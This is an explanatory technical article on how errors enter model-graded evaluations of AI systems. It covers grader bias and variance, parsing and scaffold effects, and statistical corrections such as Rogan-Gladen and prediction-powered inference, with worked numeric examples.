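# Measurement error in model-graded evaluations of frontier AI

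## How a grading pipeline works and where its errors enter

A model-graded evaluation is a test of an AI system in which a language model marks the answers. The tested model might write an essay, answer a biology question or spend an hour repairing software. A second model, the model grader, then scores the result, usually against a written set of criteria called a rubric. Researchers also call the grader an LLM judge, an autograder or an autorater. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes automated tests of this kind as increasingly central to measuring and comparing AI capabilities.

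Model graders took over work from word-overlap metrics and human experts. Word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. They cost almost nothing, but they give low scores to correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. Human experts read for meaning, but they are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of long answers. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) note that model graders cost less than people, can follow custom instructions and can explain their marks. They also note that model graders agree closely with human graders in some domains but poorly in specialised ones such as biology.

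A grading pipeline includes every step from running the tested model on a task to reporting the score. Grading is one of these steps, and errors can enter at any of them.

### One task, from run to claim

Suppose an evaluator builds 100 tasks to test whether a model can check other people's statistics. In one task, the model receives a folder with farm data, an analysis script and a short paper claiming that irrigation raises crop yields by 2.6%. The script mistakenly counts some farms twice. The model must find the mistake, correct and rerun the script, and write a report that gives the new estimate and explains what went wrong. The rubric awards one point each for finding the duplicate farms, leaving a script that runs, reporting the correct estimate of 1.8%, explaining why the duplicates inflated the original estimate, and naming a remaining weakness in the analysis.

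A language model only produces text, so the evaluator runs it inside a **scaffold**, also called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its context and ends the run. This scaffold ends every run after 40 commands. The model works in small steps, has a corrected script by command 38, and runs out of commands before it writes the report. It keeps two points and loses three for work it was about to finish. The command limit lowers scores more for models that work in small steps than for models that work in large ones, so it also distorts comparisons between models. Computing resources affect scores too. Engineers at Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, between the least and the most generous resources.

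Suppose the run does finish. A **parser**, a short piece of code, searches the report for the estimate and passes it to the grader. In the report, the model explains that the published 2.6% falls to 1.8% once each farm is counted only once. The parser keeps the first percentage it finds, so the grader receives 2.6% and the model loses a point even though its answer of 1.8% was correct.

Published benchmarks contain similar choices. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, read the scoring code of eight benchmarks that use questions about images. One of them, the industrial-inspection benchmark MMAD, has 13 scripts that share a parser. Eleven keep the last option letter in an answer and two keep the first, which changed one reasoning model's accuracy by 9.5 points. The effect was larger when an answer contained no letter. In that case, MMAD's code picks the option whose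 spelling is closest to the answer, so it counts "The object is a nail" as "Yes" to a question about defects. When Hasan and Lwowski compared this rule with one that marks such answers wrong, accuracy on identical outputs differed by 21 to 22 points for two of their five models. The other three gave clean letters, and their scores did not change.

Parsing fails more often for some models than for others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports failure rates on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, of 7.4% for the largest Llama-3 model tested and 25.2% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Such differences can reverse a ranking. In the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B beat Qwen-3-32B on the general-knowledge test MMLU when pattern-matching code extracted the answers, but lost to it according to both human readers and a model grader.

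The **model grader** then decides whether to award each of the five points. If the report wrongly blames missing values for the inflated estimate, but does so in fluent and confident prose, the grader may award the point for the explanation and raise the score. It may also lower the score by failing a correct explanation because it expected a different one. The net effect depends on the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct outputs it passes) and specificity (the share of incorrect outputs it fails). The grader may also mark the same report differently on different days, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* names vague rubrics as one cause. The choice of grader can change which agent ranks first. Huang (2026), in the preprint *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, looked at AgentRewardBench, where both experts and model graders had labelled the same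 agents' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, while GPT-4o ranked first under the labels from a GPT-4o mini grader.

Then the pipeline **combines the grades**. Suppose the model meets each of five criteria on 90% of tasks, and its failures on different criteria are independent. The average share of criteria met is 90%, but the share of tasks on which it meets all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Either figure is a valid summary, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports both kinds for the same grades on 615 questions. The error enters when someone publishes the 90% and readers take it for the share of analyses that the model checked properly. Repeated attempts create the same ambiguity. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75% of them succeeds at least once in three tries 98% of the time, and on all three tries 42%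 of the time.

Last, the evaluator compares the total with a **threshold** to decide what to claim about the model. For example, the evaluator might have announced that a model scoring 80% or more "can check statistical work unsupervised". A few points of error from any earlier stage can then change whether the model qualifies. Something close to this happened with CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its developers had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 78%. The developers then found that the automatic grading had rejected valid answers on eight tasks, partly because it didn't allow for tiny rounding differences and partly because the tasks had more than one sound interpretation.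 They regraded those eight and dropped a ninth task that nobody could reproduce any longer, which raised the score to 95%. When they built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20% and these faults hardly showed, because a grading fault that rejects unusual correct answers takes the most points from models that produce many correct answers.

### Target quantity, bias and variance

To judge whether a score is wrong, evaluators must first define its **target quantity**, the exact quantity it is meant to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. They often leave it vague. NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards institute in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. In the example, chance in the selection of the 100 tasks adds error if the evaluator is making a claim about statistical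 checking in general, but not if the evaluator cares only about those tasks.

Once the target is fixed, a single identity covers every fault described above:

reported score = target quantity + bias + random error

**Bias** is error that pushes scores in one direction and does not shrink with more data. Random error changes between repetitions and averages out to zero, and **variance** measures the spread it produces. A repetition may use the same settings or equally acceptable ones, such as a reworded prompt or another competent grader. The preprint *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) applies this distinction to a grader's individual verdicts, treating the mean error over repeated runs as systematic and the rest as random. Exact string matching gives the same verdict on every run, so it has no random error in this sense. In the preprint's data, it rejected 48 of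 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so all of its errors lowered scores.

Evaluators who want a more precise score usually add tasks. This helps with only part of the error. In simplified form, for a pipeline with one grader and one prompt,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks ÷ number of tasks) + variance from the choice of grader and prompt

In an invented but plausible example, scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the overall score varies across acceptable graders and prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 100 tasks, the tasks contribute 40 ÷ √100 = 4 points, and the combined standard error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. With 1,600 tasks, the tasks contribute only 1 point, but the combined standard error is still √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 points. Adding more tasks can't bring it below 3. If the scaffold's command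 limit lowers the model's score by 6 points on average, that bias stays at 6 points regardless of the number of tasks.

A larger test can mislead more. Even without bias, a 95% confidence interval computed from the tasks alone contains the target about 88% of the time with 100 tasks, but less than half the time with 1,600. Messing (2026) found this pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and reported it in a preprint, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Someone who always uses the same grader will never notice the error this interval leaves out, because with a fixed grader it acts as a constant offset, just as a bias does.

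**Reliability** is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. **Validity** is how well a score reflects what it is claimed to measure. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. MMAD's spelling rule likewise returns the same score for the same stored outputs every time, so rerunning the pipeline cannot expose an error that the rule makes on every run.

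Validity also requires more than correct marking. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the tasks should cover all the important aspects of an ability, and the results should correlate with tests of similar abilities but not with tests of different ones. If duplicate rows were the only kind of mistake in every script in the example, even flawless grading would show little about a model's skill at checking statistics.

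### Three targets behind one number

Suppose the model scores 76% on the 100 tasks. One reader takes this as the model's ability in a fixed scaffold used for every model in the comparison. Another takes it as the best performance anyone could get from the model with good prompts, tools and enough time, which matters when assessing what a determined misuser could do. A company about to buy the product cares about the deployed system, which is the model in the scaffold its staff will use.

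Now a second laboratory runs the same model in its own scaffold and reports 88% instead of 76%. If the goal is to compare models in a fixed scaffold, the extra 12 points are error, because they would make this model look better than a rival tested in the weaker scaffold. But a company choosing between two products built on the same model wants to measure that difference. As an estimate of the model's best achievable performance, 88% is closer than 76%, but may still be too low, since a third scaffold could do better. It could also be too high if the laboratory tuned its scaffold on the tasks it reported. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to tune on separate tasks. It also advises them to always score models the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the goal of the test.

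CORE-Bench's developers met this problem too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the standard scaffold they had built to compare models on equal terms, and 78% in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The 42% was reasonable for comparing models but was a very poor measure of what Opus 4.5 could do. Huang concludes more generally that a leaderboard row describes a whole configuration of model, scaffold, tools, stopping rule, grader and budget. A claim about the model alone needs extra evidence, such as results from several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), a preprint, adds the benchmark's version and the date, since a change in either can change the same model's score.

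### Grading formats and the human yardstick

Grading takes different forms. In pointwise grading, the grader scores one output on a scale, such as 1 to 5 against a rubric. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs. In grading against a reference answer, it decides whether the output matches a known correct one. The farm task combines two of these forms, with the point for reporting 1.8% graded against a reference answer and the other four graded pointwise.

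Each grading format introduces its own errors. A lenient pointwise grader can raise every model's score by the same amount, which preserves the ranking but makes comparisons with a threshold unreliable. Pairwise comparison needs no scoring scale, but it doesn't measure absolute quality, and the grader may favour an output because of the order in which the two are presented. Grading against a reference answer depends on the quality of the reference. Some of the 48 correct answers that exact matching rejected were paraphrases, and others were rejected because the reference was incomplete or partly wrong.

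Whatever the format, evaluators need an outside standard to measure a grader's error, and they usually use human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that evaluators need a calibration set, a sample of outputs labeled by both people and the grader, to correct the grader's bias. But people make mistakes too. Hasan and Lwowski asked two readers to identify which option, if any, each answer had chosen. This is about the easiest task in the field, yet the readers disagreed on 2 of 40 answers. Readers have far more room to disagree when they grade essays or laboratory protocols.

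Dev and colleagues warn against treating human labels as a gold standard, and the "true" scores in their own datasets were constructed in several ways. They used a combined grade from two or three experts for student essays, the average of three experts' grades for biology answers, the sum of three people's marks for a test of harmful requests, and a single expert's verdict for each run of a DNA-ordering agent. Averaging hides how much the experts disagreed, and disagreement can't be measured at all when only one expert judged a run. When a model grader disagrees with a human label, either may be wrong, so a correction that moves the grader's scores towards the labels will also reproduce the labels' mistakes.

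## Systematic grader error and its correction with human labels

Failing correct outputs and passing incorrect ones are separate mistakes, and a calibration set shows how often a grader makes each. If people judged 100 outputs correct and the grader passed 90 of them, its **sensitivity** is 0.9. If people judged another 100 incorrect and the grader failed 80 of them, its **specificity** is 0.8. **Youden's J** combines the two:

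J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

This grader has a J of 0.7. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader whose verdicts don't depend on the output has a J of 0, whether it passes everything or passes outputs at random. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that evaluators more often report the plain rate of agreement with people. That rate can be high even when the grader is useless. When 90% of outputs are correct, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time.

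### How the two errors distort a score

Let θ be the share of outputs that are truly correct. The grader passes correct outputs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and incorrect ones at a rate of 1 − specificity. The expected raw score is therefore

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

or, after collecting the terms in θ,

p = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

With the grader above, a model that truly succeeds on 60% of tasks gets a raw score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A model that truly succeeds on 90% gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, which is 30 multiplied by J. Grader error also shifts thresholds, so a model must truly succeed on about 86% of tasks to reach a raw score of 80%.

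The direction of the error depends on how good the model is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that raw scores are too high when θ is below (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and too low when it is above. For this grader the threshold is two thirds. As models improve, the grader has fewer wrong answers to pass by mistake and more right answers to fail by mistake, so it can overstate the scores of one generation and understate those of the next.

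So far the grader has had the same error rates for every model. If they differ between models, the ranking itself can be wrong. Suppose model A succeeds on 60% of tasks and has a raw score of 0.62, as before. Model B succeeds on 55%, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, and the grader's specificity falls to 0.6 on B's outputs. B's raw score is then 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.675, which is 5.5 points higher than A's even though B's true success rate is 5 points lower.

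### Answer order and length

Several known biases can make a grader's error rates differ between models. Most of the recent measurements of these biases come from preprints.

Norman and colleagues measured how answer order affects pairwise comparison. They gave 21 graders pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with expert preferences, and presented each pair in both orders. A grader without position bias would pick the first slot half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. With Qwen 3 8B as grader, a model whose answers were always in the favoured slot would beat an equally good rival about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest position bias, yet both scored above 0.95 for test-retest reliability, where 1 means identical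 verdicts on every run.

A small error on one task doesn't guarantee a small error on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of article summaries, and classed 908 of the model's comparisons as affected by order. In 794 of them, the model chose whichever summary was shown second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever was shown first.

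Swapping the order lets an evaluator separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a slot. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts verdicts to numbers, from +2 for "first answer much better" to −2 for "second answer much better". A preference for the answer (q) changes sign when the answer moves to the other slot, and a preference for the slot (b) does not:

verdict in the original order = q + b

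verdict in the swapped order = −q + b

Half the difference between the two verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b. If the grader returns +2 in the original order and 0 after the swap, both equal 1, so the grader slightly prefers the answer originally shown first and has an equally slight preference for the first slot. The calculation treats the five verdicts as evenly spaced, and it can go wrong near the ends of the scale, where the grader cannot report a stronger preference.

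Averaging over both answer orders removes a constant preference for one position from the win rate, but it can't correct for what the grader missed in the answers. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four graders on pairs with a known better answer. A grader's original verdict was right 60–69% of the time when the grader chose the same answer in both orders, but only 47–51% of the time, about chance, when swapping the order changed its choice.

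Length bias, once a standard complaint about model graders, now looks small or inconsistent. Norman and colleagues found correlations of at most about 0.01 between verdicts and the difference in length, for all 21 graders under a single set of instructions. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four graders and found the bias in three of them. But simple win rates and correlations, like those in the first two studies, don't control for quality. If longer answers contain more correct material, a fair grader would choose them more often, so the 53.7% win rate might not reflect any bias. A correlation near zero could also hide a bias towards length if the longer answers were worse.

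### The grader's own model and its relatives

Measurements of self-preference also have to separate bias from quality, because a strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a grader gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank that outside graders give the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect, so the graders must mostly have been responding to something in the answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in all the graders it tested on tasks that combine images and text.

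The evidence on related models is weaker. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) argues that comparisons between model families also need an adjustment for quality, and studies that make one disagree:

- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as graders. They were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family, after allowing for each grader's strictness and each model's failure rate.
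- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama graders favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points compared with the other graders, while a large Qwen grader marked its relatives down by 2.8.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect that it could distinguish from chance.

Only the last of these three subtracted human scores for the same answers. The other two compared graders with one another, and a grader that scores models from its own family higher than other graders do may occasionally be right. Present evidence gives evaluators good reason not to let a model grade itself, and a weaker reason to avoid graders from the same family as the model being graded.

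A grader that favours a model has higher sensitivity and lower specificity on that model's outputs, and both raise the model's score.

### Graders weaker than the models they grade

A grader often has to work out the answer itself to tell whether an output is correct. Norman and colleagues found that graders differ far more when there is a right answer. On MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 85% of pairs and Qwen 3 8B on 81%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the figures were 96% and 65%.

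*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a weak grader can completely reverse a ranking, because it marks a better model wrong on questions that the model answers correctly and the grader does not. For example, a grader might mark a test of yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 70% of which are right. Model X gets those same 70% right plus another 10%, so its true score is 80%. The grader passes X on the 70% where both are right and on the 20% where both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are identical, so X scores 90%. Model Y gets the same 70% right plus another 20%, so its true score is 90%. The grader passes Y on the 70% where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong, but fails it on the 20% where only Y is right, so Y scores 80%.

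The effect also appears in real data, although real models don't improve on each other so neatly. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, as the answer key for MMLU, the ranking of ten leading models changed considerably. Using GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, reversed the order of Claude Sonnet and two artificially improved versions of it.

A high agreement rate offers little protection against systematic error. A grader that agrees with the truth on 95% of outputs is wrong on the other 5%, and those errors could all go in one direction. It could add 5 points to one model's score and take 5 from another's. Without further information about the errors, such a grader can be trusted to rank two models only if their true scores are more than 10 points apart.

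### Estimating several biases at once

An evaluation may contain several of these biases together. A grader might be strict in general, lenient towards its own model and fond of long answers, while its own model happens to write the longest answers. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, propose separating the effects with a regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each mark as the visible result of an underlying score, which in simplified form is

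underlying score = average + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect + length effect

The grader effect is how strict a grader is across all models. The model effect is the quality that the evaluation is meant to measure. The grader-by-model effect is how much a grader's scores for a particular model differ from what the grader's usual strictness and the model's usual quality would predict, and it would include any self-preference. The length effect can differ between graders, so if some graders are human, the evaluator can check whether the model grader rewards length more than they do.

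For marks from 1 to 10, the regression also estimates the points on the underlying scale where one mark changes to the next, so it doesn't have to assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. The fitting is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for every effect. The effects are in the arbitrary units of the underlying scale, so the evaluator has to simulate marks from the fitted model to see how much an effect changes them.

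The method can also show why graders disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement between people and model graders was below zero, but it rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's general strictness. The graders had mostly been applying the same judgement with different strictness, which an evaluator can correct.

All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show that the method can find such effects but not how large the effects usually are. *CAREBench* used a regression of the same general kind on real grades. In either case, calling an effect a bias requires human marks in the data, because a regression on model graders alone shows which graders differ but not which are wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial*, a short introduction to the method, also stresses that evaluators need to check a grader on the specific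 task they plan to use it for.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who just needs the right score can correct for the total error without knowing its causes. The formula for the raw score was p = J × θ + (1 − specificity). Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by J gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends using it for model graders and estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set.

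The correction recovers the true values for the two models above, and their correct order, provided each model has its own calibration set. For A, it gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7 = 0.60. For B, whose J is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, it gives (0.675 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.55.

Labels are expensive, however, and an evaluator who already has them for A may be tempted to reuse A's error rates for B. That gives (0.675 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.68. B's false lead over A grows from 5.5 points to about 8, because dividing by 0.7 stretches every difference between raw scores, including false ones. Fiedler (2026), in the preprint *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general size of the mistake. When model B borrows model A's calibration,

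error in B's score = (θ of B × difference in J − difference in specificity) ÷ J of A

where both differences are B's value minus A's. Here that is (0.55 × −0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 0.7, or about 0.13, which is the distance from 0.55 to 0.68. The smaller the borrowed J, the larger the error from any given mismatch.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that a calibration set can be reused on new outputs with a different share of correct answers. This holds as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity depend only on whether an output is correct. Self-preference and bias toward persuasive writing both violate that condition.

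The correction also adds noise, even with the right calibration set. Suppose people label a random 200 of A's outputs, and the grader alone marks another 1,000. The raw score has a standard error of 1.5 points, but it is biased. The correction removes the bias but raises the standard error to 4.1 points. Without the grader, the share of the 200 that people judged correct would have a standard error of only 3.5 points. The corrected estimate is worse here because it uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, and not to measure A's accuracy directly.

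*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* identifies when human labels alone are better. It also reduces noise through the choice of outputs to label. The evaluator starts with about ten correct and ten incorrect outputs, then collects more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) approaches the problem from the other side. It starts with the human score and uses the grader to make it more precise. An improved version called PPI++ works like this:

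1. People label a random sample of the model's outputs. Say they label 200 of A's outputs and judge 57% correct.
2. The grader marks the same 200 and passes 59%.
3. The grader marks the other 1,000 outputs and passes 62%.
4. The evaluator takes the difference between the grader's two pass rates, which is 3 points. A constant bias can't explain it, because the same grader marked the same model both times. The likely reason is that the 200 outputs happened to be slightly worse than the rest.
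5. The evaluator moves the human score up by a fraction of that difference, written λ. With a λ of 0.6, the estimate is 0.57 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.588.

In general,

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (grader's score on the rest − grader's score on the sample)

If the labelled outputs are a random sample, the difference in brackets averages out to zero however biased the grader is, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The choice of λ affects only the variance. A λ of 0 ignores the grader, and a λ of 1 gives the original PPI. The best value is

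λ = covariance of human and grader verdicts ÷ (variance of grader verdicts × (1 + labelled outputs ÷ unlabelled outputs))

For A, λ is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 2.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone and 4.1 for Rogan-Gladen. A worse grader reduces the covariance and therefore λ, so the estimate moves towards the score from the human labels alone. Rogan-Gladen instead divides by a smaller J, which increases its standard error.

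Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the advantage is general. In large samples, even the original PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen. For pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance theoretically possible for this kind of data.

However, PPI++ needs labels from the model under test. Suppose an evaluator has labels only for A and wants to score a new model, C, whose true success rate is 90%. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, it scores C at 0.83 and A at 0.62. PPI++ with a λ of 0.6 then gives 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.21, or about 0.73, which is far too low, while Rogan-Gladen gives exactly 0.90. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is correct here only when λ is 1 ÷ J, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen. An evaluator who uses labels from another model must therefore assume that the grader's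 error rates are the same for both models, whichever formula they use.

With very few labels, accepting some bias can reduce total error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, using the labels to confine the error rates to a plausible range. This stops a small, unlucky calibration set from producing absurd corrections, but it introduces bias if the range is wrong. The method reduced mean squared error, which counts both bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with other methods. A version that treats outputs separately according to the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

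### Fiedler's test on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested these corrections against known answers, using the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and showed their reasoning. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then graded the reasoning without seeing the final answer letter. A third of the questions formed the calibration set, with the answer key standing in for human labels, and the rest formed the test set.

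In biology, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 71.8% for Qwen 2.5. The table gives the estimated difference, Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | +0.048 |
| Raw scores | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration for both | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) |
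| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) | −0.066 (−0.641 to +0.346) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | +0.137 (+0.042 to +0.224) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Shared calibration roughly doubled or tripled the error, and its intervals still excluded zero. With Mistral Large as grader, shared calibration estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%. The error came mostly from a difference in sensitivity, as both graders passed nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only about 75% of Gemma 3's. Family preference can't explain this difference, since the other grader, Gemma 4, also rejected many of Gemma 3's correct answers. Averaging the two graders' verdicts would not have removed the error, because they had almost the same bias despite coming from different companies.

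With separate calibration, Rogan-Gladen no longer confidently favoured the wrong model, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the correct direction of the difference with the same number of labels as shared calibration, but it overestimated the size about threefold, and its interval with Mistral Large missed the true value. Doubling the labels narrowed the intervals without changing the estimates much, so the intervals with both graders missed the true value. This is probably because J for Gemma 3 was only 0.09 with one grader and 0.18 with the other. PPI++ gives such a grader little weight and relies heavily on the labelled third of the questions, where Gemma 3's lead was probably larger than in the rest.

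Fiedler recommends checking J for each model and the difference in J between models before trusting a corrected comparison. Both checks gave clear warnings in biology but not in mathematics, where J was moderate for both models and the difference in J was within the margin of error. The models were practically tied in mathematics, with a true difference of +0.003, yet shared calibration gave estimates of −0.089 and −0.057, again with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ gave −0.009 and −0.008, with intervals that included the true value.

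Raw scores can also give almost exactly the right difference between two models by accident, when the errors in their scores happen to be nearly equal. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the two models at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

The graders' error rates in this study are probably higher than in a typical evaluation. The graders were instructed to pass only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but the answer key records only the final letter. If a model reasoned badly and still picked the right letter, a grader that followed its instructions would have failed the answer and been counted as wrong. The study is therefore better evidence of how the corrections fail than of how often they fail.

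### How many human labels a grader can save

In the PPI++ example, 200 labels and a grader gave the same precision as about 340 labels without one. More grader verdicts would help a little further, but there is a ceiling. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass/fail scores no unbiased method can multiply the effective number of labels by more than

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true verdicts and the grader's. For model A, ρ² is about 0.5, so even a million verdicts from this grader would only make 200 labels worth about 400.

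Their main theorem concerns graders that are no better than the model they grade. If the grader's agreement with the truth is at least 0.5 and no higher than the model's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at best halve the number of labels needed.

The model that succeeds on 90% of tasks meets this condition. The grader correctly grades 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 89% of its outputs, just below the model's own 90% success rate. Out of 100 outputs, 10 are wrong, and the grader fails 8 of those. It also fails 9 of the 90 that are right. More than half of its 17 fails are therefore mistakes, which makes them a poor guide to where the model went wrong. The ceiling here is about 1.45, so 200 human labels combined with the grader are equivalent to at most 290 human labels alone.

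This is discouraging for frontier models, because a newly released model may well be better than any available grader. In that case, an evaluator who would need 1,000 expert labels without a grader would still need at least 500 with one. In practice the reduction was often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a grader could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama-3 70B, and rose above two only when leading models of the time graded the far weaker Llama-2 7B.

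Having the grader report a probability instead of a pass or fail raised the savings in their experiments, but they prove that the same factor-of-two limit holds for PPI under a similar condition. Sampling separately from different groups of questions also rarely gained more than a factor of two for the strongest models. The theorem doesn't cover methods that accept some bias, such as the one from Shen and colleagues.

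The largest exception is work that is easier to check than to do. The theorem's condition compares the grader's success at grading with the model's success at the task, which can differ widely. In the farm task from the previous section, the model has to find the duplicate farms, but the grader has a rubric that names them, so it might grade reports accurately even if it could never have found the error itself. Under a more general version of the theorem, a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit from two to four. An evaluator can check whether the grader is more accurate than the model by comparing the grader's agreement rate on the calibration set with the share of outputs that people judged correct.

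## Variance from the choice of grader, prompt and run

A calibration set measures the error of one grader with one prompt. Another evaluator could choose a different competent grader, word the grading prompt differently or run everything again, and any of these would change the score a little. Researchers measure this variation with **generalizability theory**, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people. Its use on model graders is recent, and most of the results come from preprints.

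### Estimating each source of variance from a pilot

The method starts with a small pilot in which every grader marks every output several times with each version of the prompt. Statisticians call this a crossed design. Because all the graders mark the same outputs, a gap between their averages can't come from differences between the outputs, as it could if each grader marked a different half.

Suppose three graders mark the same 100 outputs, and their average marks are 70, 73 and 76 out of 100. The variance of these averages is 9. Some of this variance would appear even if the graders were equally strict, because each grader is unusually harsh or lenient on particular outputs and also makes random errors. If these two effects together give a single mark a standard deviation of 20 points, they add 20² ÷ 100 = 4 to the variance of each average. The remaining 9 − 4 = 5 comes from differences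 in overall strictness, which therefore have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

Similar subtractions give a variance for each of the other sources. These include interactions, such as when one grader is unusually harsh on certain outputs, or when a change in prompt wording makes one grader stricter but doesn't affect another. The pilot needs to grade each combination more than once because, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, a single mark isn't enough to distinguish a consistent effect of that combination from random variation between runs.

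A pilot with few graders gives only a rough estimate of how much graders' averages vary. If those averages follow a bell curve, three averages with a standard deviation of 3 points are compatible with a true standard deviation from about 1.6 to 19 points. The main studies of model graders so far have used three to five graders.

The prompts in a pilot must also set the same task. Messing requires them to use the same rubric and answer format and to call for the same amount of reasoning. One of his five prompts for the multiple-choice test MMLU left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the answers to it broke off early. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%, so he excluded that prompt.

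### Projecting the error of other designs

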